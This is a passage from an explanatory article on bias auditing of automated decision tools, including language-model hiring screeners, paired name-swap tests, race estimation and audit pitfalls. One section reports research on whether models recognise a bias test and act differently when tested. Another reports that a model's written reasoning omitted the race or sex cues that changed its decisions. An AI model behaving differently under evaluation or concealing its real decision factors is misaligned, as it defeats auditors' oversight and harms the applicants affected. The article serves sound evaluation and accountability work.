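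Adding more measures to an audit doesn't remove this limit. Smola and Smola proved that whenever the data for two groups differ, a tool can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate some other one. In the proof, any difference between the groups' data counts as a possible violation, including differences nobody would consider unfair, so the result shouldn't worry an auditor who has chosen the criteria carefully. But it does mean that no audit can certify a tool as fair in general.

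Choosing the criteria means deciding which mistakes are worst, which depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads. The same score can also serve different purposes. Chouldechova mentions that officials use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a federal risk tool, partly to direct support to people at high risk. In that use, a false negative leaves someone without help, while a false positive does much less harm.

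A court can therefore reduce the harm from errors without changing the tool. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) finds that, in Broward County, the policy that best protects public safety produces large racial disparities, and that equalising the usual fairness measures means releasing more high-risk defendants. It also proposes raising the threshold for everyone, or changing the decision so that mistakes do less harm. If a county responded to a higher score with supervision in the community instead of jail, errors would do much less harm to the 805 Black and 349 white defendants who had higher scores but no new arrest, although the false positive rates would still be 45% and 23%.

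## How are language models tested for bias in decisions about people?

An employer can use a language model to screen job applicants without any records of past employees. The model has already learned from a large body of general text, and the user directs it with written instructions, called a prompt. For example, the employer can give it a job description and a résumé and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. Before anyone has applied, a tester has no applicant pool from which to calculate selection rates and no record of who did the job well. The prompt and its context can also change the model's behaviour, so one test doesn't cover all its uses.

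Selection rates can be hard to interpret even when there is a pool of applicants. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. If only applicants rated 5 went forward, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants had the higher rate, and with a threshold of 3 there was almost no gap. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have separated bias in the model from real differences between the applicants. The researchers therefore had the model rate the same applications under different names.

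### The paired test, step by step

The method comes from field experiments on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, roughly 9.7% against 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to the review of earlier work in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

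Gaebler and colleagues adapted the design to language models as follows:

1. Take a real application and remove the applicant's name, title, pronouns and college, along with other giveaways such as a mention of a husband.
2. Make eight copies, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Give each copy a name that strongly signals its group, and matching pronouns.
3. Ask the model, in a separate request, to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.
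4. Have the model rate every copy under the same prompt.
5. Compare the ratings of copies that differ only in race or sex, and average the differences over all the applications.

The last step needs many applications because a model can rate the same text differently each time. Suppose repeated ratings of one application have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which would hide a bias of 0.1. Averaging over 801 applications reduces this random variation to about 0.7 ÷ √801 = 0.025, which is small enough to detect a bias of 0.1.

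For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs in which the two copies get different answers matter:

gap = (pairs where only copy A advances − pairs where only copy B advances) ÷ all pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level vacancies. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively white and the other distinctively Black. Thirteen of the models also judged pairs that differed in sex. The table shows six of the models.

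| Model and release year | Only the white-named copy advanced | Only the Black-named copy advanced | Race gap, in percentage points | Sex gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.1 for white names | 1.9 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 1,099 | 1,183 | Not significant | 5.8 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 for Black names | 0.8 for women |
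| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | 0.6 for Black names | 1.9 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 1.6 for Black names | 0.7 for women |

A gap in percentage points is hard to judge without the overall rate. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the race gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 points. The model advanced 91% of candidates, so the impact ratio is about 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callbacks were rare, so a gap of 3.2 points gave a ratio of about 0.67.

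GPT-5.4-mini has no detectable race gap, but it gave the two copies different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these differences may be random, even at the least random setting. The rest suggest that the name often changed the decision, about equally in each direction. A paired test that reports only the average gap would miss these changes.

### What the test isolates

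A paired test measures how much a model responds to signals of race or sex, such as names, not the disparity in a real applicant pool. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex from the edited applications almost as well as from the originals.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, a model built for hiring, on about 10,000 real past pairings of a candidate with a job, with names masked. Candidates counted as selected if they scored at or above a model's own median. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 for Match Score and between 0.64 and 0.81 for the language models. Match Score was also more accurate, with an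 85% chance of ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, compared with 77% for the best language model.

These ratios measure something different from the gaps in the name-swapping experiments, although they look far worse. The models were not given names, and the candidates had different résumés and applied for different jobs. The lowest ratio also doesn't necessarily compare Black and white candidates. GPT-4o's 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates, while its selection rates for Black and white candidates were 65.9% and 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96.

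The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score. They counted a candidate as successful if an employer interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them. If recruiters saw Match Score before deciding, it would look more accurate than it is. The comparison is a reason to test a general-purpose model on a real pool of candidates before using it, but it is weak evidence that purpose-built models are fairer in general.

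### Which groups do the models favour?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 résumés and checked which versions were most similar to 571 job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of statistical tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages show how consistent the preferences were, but not how large.

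The published version of Gaebler and colleagues' study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), found preferences in the other direction, with the models slightly favouring women and non-white candidates. The study tested 11 models available in July 2024. According to its supplemental material, the differences in ratings amounted to a few percentage points in hiring rates. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

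*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports larger gaps. The models tested showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt that warned against it. The researchers then kept the warning and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The racial gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%.

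The researchers' most worrying result is that the gaps were hard to predict. Adding details about Meta to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. An employer who tests a model and later edits the prompt can't assume that the test result still holds.

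### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences between model generations. Of the 13 models in their study released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white names, although two of the nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The explanation is plausible because developers now do much more post-training, further training after the initial stage that teaches a model to behave as they want, including to avoid prejudice. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that post-training causes the preference for women and minorities. Neither study tested this directly, and Gao and colleagues included only one model from 2023.

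The explanation doesn't easily account for GPT-3.5, which favoured white and male candidates in their experiment but minority and female candidates in Gaebler's. The two studies may have used different releases of the model, since Gaebler and colleagues used an update from January 2024. The tasks also differed. In their experiment the model gave a yes or no on a short profile, while in Gaebler's it gave a rating based on a résumé and an interview transcript.

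The task also seems to matter for GPT-4o-mini. It advanced women slightly more often in Gao's experiment, but Keita and colleagues found that its salary estimates averaged $899 a year higher for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation. On average, every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

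Those male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names and pronouns. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager", which an employer could reasonably treat as different experience. The researchers therefore took 300 of the résumés and tested each description with both the male and the female name, title and pronouns. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the wording of the descriptions accounted for the rest.

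A language model that favours Black candidates for a job could still disadvantage Black borrowers. An abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment by Donald Bowen and colleagues, in which language models recommended denying loans to Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical applicants.

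Averages can also hide opposite effects within a group. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the researchers' summary of their 2025 experiment on five leading models, reports that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. If a model raises Black women's scores and lowers Black men's by the same amount, a test that compares only Black and white applicants will find no difference.

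Most of these findings concern models that developers have since replaced, including all the models in the Wilson and Gaebler studies and the commercial models that Karvonen and Marks tested. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026 but included the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. These findings are evidence about how such tests behave and about products that still run on old models, but they are a poor guide to what an employer would find with a new model.

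### What does a name signal?

A paired test isolates the effect of group membership only if the name conveys nothing else. But names also suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues point out, and they hint at age because first names go in and out of fashion. A model that marks down an applicant with a Black-sounding name may be responding to race, to the social class it associates with the name, or to both. The distinction matters for explaining the cause, but it matters less to the applicant, who loses the interview in either case.

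How often a name appears in ordinary text can also affect the results. Wilson and Caliskan chose names partly by their frequency, and the racial group that the models favoured in most cases could change when they matched frequencies between groups differently. Gaebler and colleagues found that particular names had small effects in their study. Using many names for each group reduces the risk that one unusual name skews the results, but it doesn't help if all the names for a group share the same association with class.

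Some researchers also include a copy with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified candidate lower with any Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Comparing only the named groups would not reveal this.

Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and instead added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing, but they acknowledge that a college signals prestige and region as well as race.

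### Can a model recognise the test?

A model may behave differently if it recognises a bias test, and four identical résumés with different names look like one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied whether this happens, using 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged invented job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. In some requests, they ranked four candidates at once and could declare ties.

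When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models tied them every time. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked openly what such a request was for, the models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties therefore don't show what a model would do with real applicants, who are never identical.

The researchers then disguised the test as a ranking of applications that differed in quality. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. When asked an open-ended question about these sets, the models mentioned a bias test only 2% of the time. In a multiple-choice question, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of control sets with no racial contrast, so the question itself probably suggested the answer.

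None of the study's 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, as large an effect as any the study found for race. For hiring, the data ruled out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black names, but for lending and medical triage they could rule out only larger penalties.

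Vohra and Ravikiran's result is the best evidence here on recent models, and it is encouraging. But they used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, with minimal prompts. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with simple prompts, and gaps appeared only when they added realistic detail. Vohra and Ravikiran's result therefore can't rule out bias when a real employer uses a longer prompt.

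Their study also shows how easily a paired test can go wrong. In one check, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points, but the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared matching applications, the effect fell to 0.01.

### Neutral answers and biased choices

Asking a model whether men make better engineers takes much less work than testing it on thousands of applications, but its answer is weak evidence of how it makes decisions. Keita and colleagues cite work by Bai and others in which models that passed explicit tests of prejudice still showed stereotyped preferences when choosing between two candidates.

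An auditor who reads only a model's written reasoning can also miss bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model did not mention race or sex in its reasoning about any of them.

Researchers have begun to test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and triage, but they offer a method and don't claim a general finding. They also correct a common mistake, which is to compare the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Even if a model treats everyone alike, the gap across six groups will be about 2.25 times as large on average, because six random numbers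 spread out more than two do, and an auditor would mistake this for bias.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday choices instead of hiring. GPT-5.4 played people of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 invented characters in each group, and chose between two reasonable actions. In one scenario, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. A personal assistant might make similar assumptions about its user.

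The researchers found 506 such cases, but this doesn't show how common the problem is, because they discarded scenarios with small differences, tried again up to three times, and kept the ones that reached statistical significance. When they repeated 306 of the cases on two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices generally followed the same order in more than 90%, so the cases were not just flukes of one model.

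They then asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved review, collecting 8,010 comparisons. People prioritized decisions with high stakes and cases in which every character in a group made the same choice. But individuals barely agreed with one another, and some dismissed a case because it matched their own stereotypes. When female characters were more likely to set off a siren when a stranger visited, one participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, while another found it realistic. Crowds can point auditors to cases they might have missed, but a low ranking does not show that a case is harmless.

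### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant wants to know whether their own result would have been different, which an average gap can't tell them. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring each candidate twice, once as they are and once with protected characteristics and known proxies set to the values of the advantaged group:

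shift = actual score − score with the advantaged group's values

Suppose applicants need a score of 70 to get an interview. A woman scores 68, but would score 73 with the advantaged group's values. Her shift is −5, and without it she would have got the interview. Another woman scores 40 and would score 50 with those values. Her shift is twice as large, but she would have been rejected anyway. The method flags only the first case for review.

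On Adult, a standard dataset of census records, Barach found that reviewing the 5% of decisions ranked highest by this method would identify 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if reviewers chose decisions by group membership alone. The comparison favors the method because the study defines harm as a decision that changes when the characteristics change, which is what the method calculates. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor hasn't listed.

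The method would be harder to apply to language models, which Barach did not test. A résumé written in ordinary prose has no "race" field to change, so an auditor has to decide which names, colleges and phrases to replace. The auditor would also have to repeat each request many times, because a single changed answer may be due to chance.

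## When are the numbers in a bias audit wrong or misleading?

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs to know who applied for which job, what group each person belongs to and whom the tool selected. To calculate error rates, the auditor also needs a record of people's actual outcomes. Auditors often lack some of this information, and a correct calculation on the wrong data can make a biased tool look fair or a fair one look biased.

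### Adding different jobs together

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs through the same screening tool.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.69 for Black applicants |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.73 for white applicants |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.92 for Black applicants |

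The pooled ratio easily passes the four-fifths rule, although the tool fails it for each job and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The tool disadvantages Black applicants for job 1 and favors them for job 2, so the disparities largely cancel out in the pooled ratio, but this doesn't help the Black applicants it rejected for job 1.

Pooling results across jobs can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Say a tool selects 60% of the applicants for one job and 20% for another, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the first job and 20 for the second, while 20 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first and 80 for the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% for white applicants and 28% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.54.

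Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hid disparities in data from pymetrics, which has applicants play 12 or 16 online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The researchers obtained 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate was 0.90 times the highest. An earlier analysis by pymetrics, which also pooled the data, likewise found nothing that would prompt official scrutiny.

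When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% showed it against Asian applicants, after correction for multiple tests. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people, respectively. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Even combining positions by type of occupation, such as management or sales, hid nearly all of this adverse impact.

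pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model that it builds, so these results also suggest that a test during development is a poor guide to how a model will treat the people who actually apply. American guidelines define adverse impact job by job, which supports the researchers' approach. But New York City's guidance for its audit law appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers into one ratio.

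The study has large gaps. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race, so they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. As they expect, they probably undercounted the people and positions affected, but the *share* of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among those they couldn't test. The data are four years old and come from one vendor, whose games differ a lot from résumé screening. The researchers could not test whether the games predict job performance or whether a less discriminatory model was available, and they did not know how employers used the recommendations.

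Bommasani and colleagues also looked for people the models rejected for every position they applied to, which impact ratios don't show. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, though only 522 people applied to exactly that many. One reason for the excess is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so they took the same results to every employer. Also, 42 models served more than one company. When the researchers checked the 83,000 applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large companies, rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions.

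In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of them. But people who applied only to a plausible range of jobs would have needed about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent of one another.

### Small and overlapping groups

Testing each job separately leaves fewer people in each comparison, so an audit is more likely to miss a real disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50% of 1,000 white applicants for a job, and would select 40% of Black applicants in the long run. If only 30 Black people apply, the gap is statistically significant only when the tool selects nine or fewer of them, which happens about 18% of the time. Detecting this disparity 80% of the time would take about 240 Black applicants.

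An auditor can recover some of this lost power by calculating the shortfall within each job and adding up the results. This avoids comparing people who applied for different jobs, although a shortfall in one job can still cancel out a surplus in another.

The problem gets worse when an auditor looks at combinations such as race and sex. In the pymetrics data, 1.75% of the positions tested showed adverse impact against women as a whole, but 8.5% showed it against Black women, and those positions received 43.8% of Black women's applications. Part of this increase comes from how the impact ratio is calculated. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and the highest of eight rates (four racial groups of each sex) will usually be higher than the highest of two, particularly when some groups are small.

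*Applied and Filtered*, the audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, had 285 records for non-binary candidates, compared with more than 240,000 each for men and women. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.5% of cases and men in 11.9%. The gap is too large to attribute to chance if the records are independent. But each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so a few people could account for many of the 285. The audit reasonably treats the result as a reason to investigate, not as a measurement of how large the disadvantage is.

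### Guessing race from a name and address

American lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage. Auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

For example, suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. If 3 in every 10,000 Black people and 1 in every 10,000 white people live in the applicant's area, the chance that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%.

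Probabilities like this can be correct and still give a badly wrong disparity. Imagine two areas with 100 applicants each. In the first, 80 are Black and 20 are white, and in the second the numbers are reversed. In both areas, a lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, so the true impact ratio is 0.63. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race sees only that the lender approved 56% of applicants in the first area and 74% in the second. The usual method counts each person in the first area as 80% Black and 20% white, and each person in the second as the reverse:

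- Black approval rate: 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 74% = 59.6%
- White approval rate: 0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 74% = 70.4%

The estimated ratio is 0.85, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule. The method assigns each area's average approval rate to everyone who lives there, so it misses the difference in treatment between Black and white neighbours.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method always understates a gap if the group does worse within every combination of surname, area and other recorded characteristics. The paper tests this on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race voters report. The rates at which Black and white voters registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points, but the method estimated a gap of 24.1. The paper's new method, which compares people with different surnames in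 the same area, estimated 48.5. The new method assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome once race, area and other recorded characteristics are known, so it would be a poor choice for testing a tool that might react to the names themselves.

The error also matters in lending. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, found that BISG understated racial disparities in approval rates for small-business loans by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) puts the disparity at about 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 points when race is estimated from images. The image-based figure is also an estimate, so the true error could be somewhat different.

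BISG can also overstate a disparity. Suppose instead that the lender approves 50% of applicants in the first area and 80% in the richer second area, regardless of race. The true approval rates are 56% for Black applicants and 74% for white applicants, a gap of 18 points. An auditor who classifies everyone in the first area as Black and everyone in the second as white will report a gap of 30 points. This mistake is realistic because *STRATA* (2025), a paper on race estimation, cites evidence that BISG often classifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white.

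*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found errors in both directions when race is estimated. It also compares estimated race with self-reported race, using data on North Carolina voters and local car insurance premiums, and finds that estimated race could shrink or enlarge the measured disparities. The error depends on how decisions vary within and between areas, which an auditor usually can't observe without knowing people's race. Reporting a range of disparities consistent with the data would be more honest than reporting a single figure, and some of the statisticians cited in the paper recommend it. If a lender passes at one end of the range and fails at the other, it has not shown that it treats the groups equally.

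### No outcomes for the people rejected

An employer learns how well applicants do in a job only if it hires them, so any test of error rates lacks this information for the people it didn't hire. Suppose a tool picks 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the employer hires all of them. Of those hired, 45 men and 36 women do well, so the tool's precision is 75% for men and 90% for women.

The true positive rate depends on how many of the rejected applicants would have done well, which nobody knows. If none would have, the rate is 100% for both groups. If all would have, it is 45 ÷ 85 = 53% for men and 36 ÷ 96 = 38% for women. The employer can't tell from its records whether the tool more often rejects men or women who would have done well, even though it has complete data on everyone it hired.

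Employers sometimes hire people with low scores, but those people are rarely typical of low scorers. If a recruiter overrules the tool only for applicants with excellent references, the low scorers who are hired will do unusually well, and the tool will look worse than it is. A better check is to advance a small random sample of the people below the threshold. The employer will advance some weaker candidates this way, but will also get evidence that the existing records can't provide. In a court, the same experiment would mean randomly releasing some defendants whom a judge would otherwise detain, which is much harder to justify.

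### Testing one tool in a longer process

Small disparities can compound over several stages. If women advance at 90% of the men's rate at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

*Applied and Filtered* followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies through the Barcelona agency's process from 2017 to 2022. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms and filters. The commercial platform TalentClue then searches the candidate database and returns profiles, from which the analyst draws up a shortlist. The employer interviews people and decides whom to hire.

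Women were 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these two figures would have found no problem, but the shortlisting rates for men and women were less even when separated by type of vacancy.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
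| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The process favoured men for full-time and better-paid work, while women did about as well as men for part-time and low-paid work. In 15 of 20 sectors, women's profiles also went to vacancies with lower minimum salaries. These findings don't establish discrimination, because the audit had no data on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. It also could not separate the effects of TalentClue's search from those of the analysts' choices. TalentClue offers sex and age as search filters, but nobody recorded whether analysts used them. The agency also did not systematically record what happened to candidates after the shortlist, so the reassuring hiring figure may be incomplete.

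Selection rates also don't show when a group is missing from the data. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the dataset contained none of them. The agency may have failed to reach them or someone may have filtered them out, but according to the audit, data cleaning could also have removed their records.

An audit of one year's data can also give a misleading picture of another year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy.

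### When no one company has all the data

The Barcelona agency never saw how TalentClue ranked candidates or whether the vendor had tested for bias. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes this as common in hiring. Vendors control the algorithms but often can't see how they perform with a particular employer's applicants. Employers choose the settings and are legally responsible, but usually can't inspect the software. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may hold applicant data that an audit needs, but they have no duty to share it.

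A disparity can also arise from a combination of products that each seem harmless. For example, a program that extracts information from résumés might fail to read foreign date formats and leave the length of some jobs blank. It doesn't choose between applicants, so it has no selection rate to audit. If another company's ranking program treats a blank as no experience, the employer's threshold could then exclude many applicants who have worked abroad. The ranking company could test its program on complete records and find nothing wrong.

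Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong, since cooperating companies could give one auditor all their data. In practice, they have little reason to do so, and the law rarely requires it. The software also changes often, so an annual audit may describe a combination of software that the employer no longer uses.

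### Picking the most flattering result

A company can get a good audit result without falsifying anything if it chooses the period, jobs or applicants with the smallest disparity. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites research showing that a company can mislead auditors by publishing a selected sample of its decisions as proof of fairness.

A company can do the same with versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, all of which would have an impact ratio of 0.75 among real applicants. In a limited test sample, chance typically shifts each measured ratio by about 0.05. The best of the 20 will show a ratio of about 0.84, and if the developer reports only that version, a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. Developers also have good reason to compare versions, because some do have smaller disparities. An auditor can tell a real improvement from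 a chance result by testing the chosen version on new data.

A more serious problem arises when a company shows auditors a different system from the one it uses, or edits a model to do well in the audit. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what auditors can detect with different levels of access. If they can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, they will not discover that someone has edited the model. With the training data and code, they can retrain the model and find manual changes, but this will not reveal that the company picked it from many versions. To check that, they also need the company to register in advance which versions it will train and how it will choose among them.

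Even with complete access to a model, an auditor can't be sure that the company uses it. The auditor should therefore select a random sample of real decisions and check that the audited model gives the same results for the same inputs. This is harder with language models, since their answers can vary between identical requests, but a large enough sample should still reveal whether the company uses a different model whose results differ in ways that matter.

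The terms of access affect how far others can rely on the findings. pymetrics could not veto Bommasani and colleagues' conclusions, and had 30 days before publication to ask the researchers to remove confidential information. But the contract barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended, so nobody can use their copy to recheck the results. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from volunteering data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

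### Privacy against measurement

Most of these problems would be smaller if organisations recorded the race, disability and other protected characteristics of everyone they assess. But an organisation can also use this data to discriminate, and a leak can expose people to harm elsewhere. To limit the danger, American credit law mostly forbids lenders to collect data on race, so auditors have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, with methods such as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). LinkedIn has developed a way to estimate race for bias measurement while protecting its members' privacy. Its paper, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), acknowledges that disparities measured from BISG estimates can still be biased.

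European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and religion, though not sex or age. The EU's AI Act made an exception for bias testing, but only for companies that develop high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Its preamble calls bias detection a substantial public interest and gives the example of a risk score that unfairly keeps some groups from getting public permits.

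An organisation may use sensitive data this way only if strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties, replace identifying details with codes where possible, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

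At the proposal stage in January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies recommended keeping such processing strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Campaigners were more critical of the text that negotiators agreed in May. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, argues that replacing names with codes is weak protection because AI tools can often re-identify people. It also warns that regulators will struggle to detect misuse in systems outside the high-risk category, which are exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objects that lawmakers made sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users.

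EDF is right that the new permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, as the regulation itself states. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Act's obligations for high-risk hiring systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. A company that prefers not to know about bias can therefore choose not to collect the data. But withholding the permission would not help disabled applicants, because nobody can calculate their selection rate without knowing which applicants are disabled, and surnames and addresses are of little use for estimating that.

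The safeguards could also make independent audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, unless the auditor counts as working under the company's control. Deleting the data protects the people in it but may prevent a later auditor from checking the original result.

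## What can be changed when a test finds a disparity?

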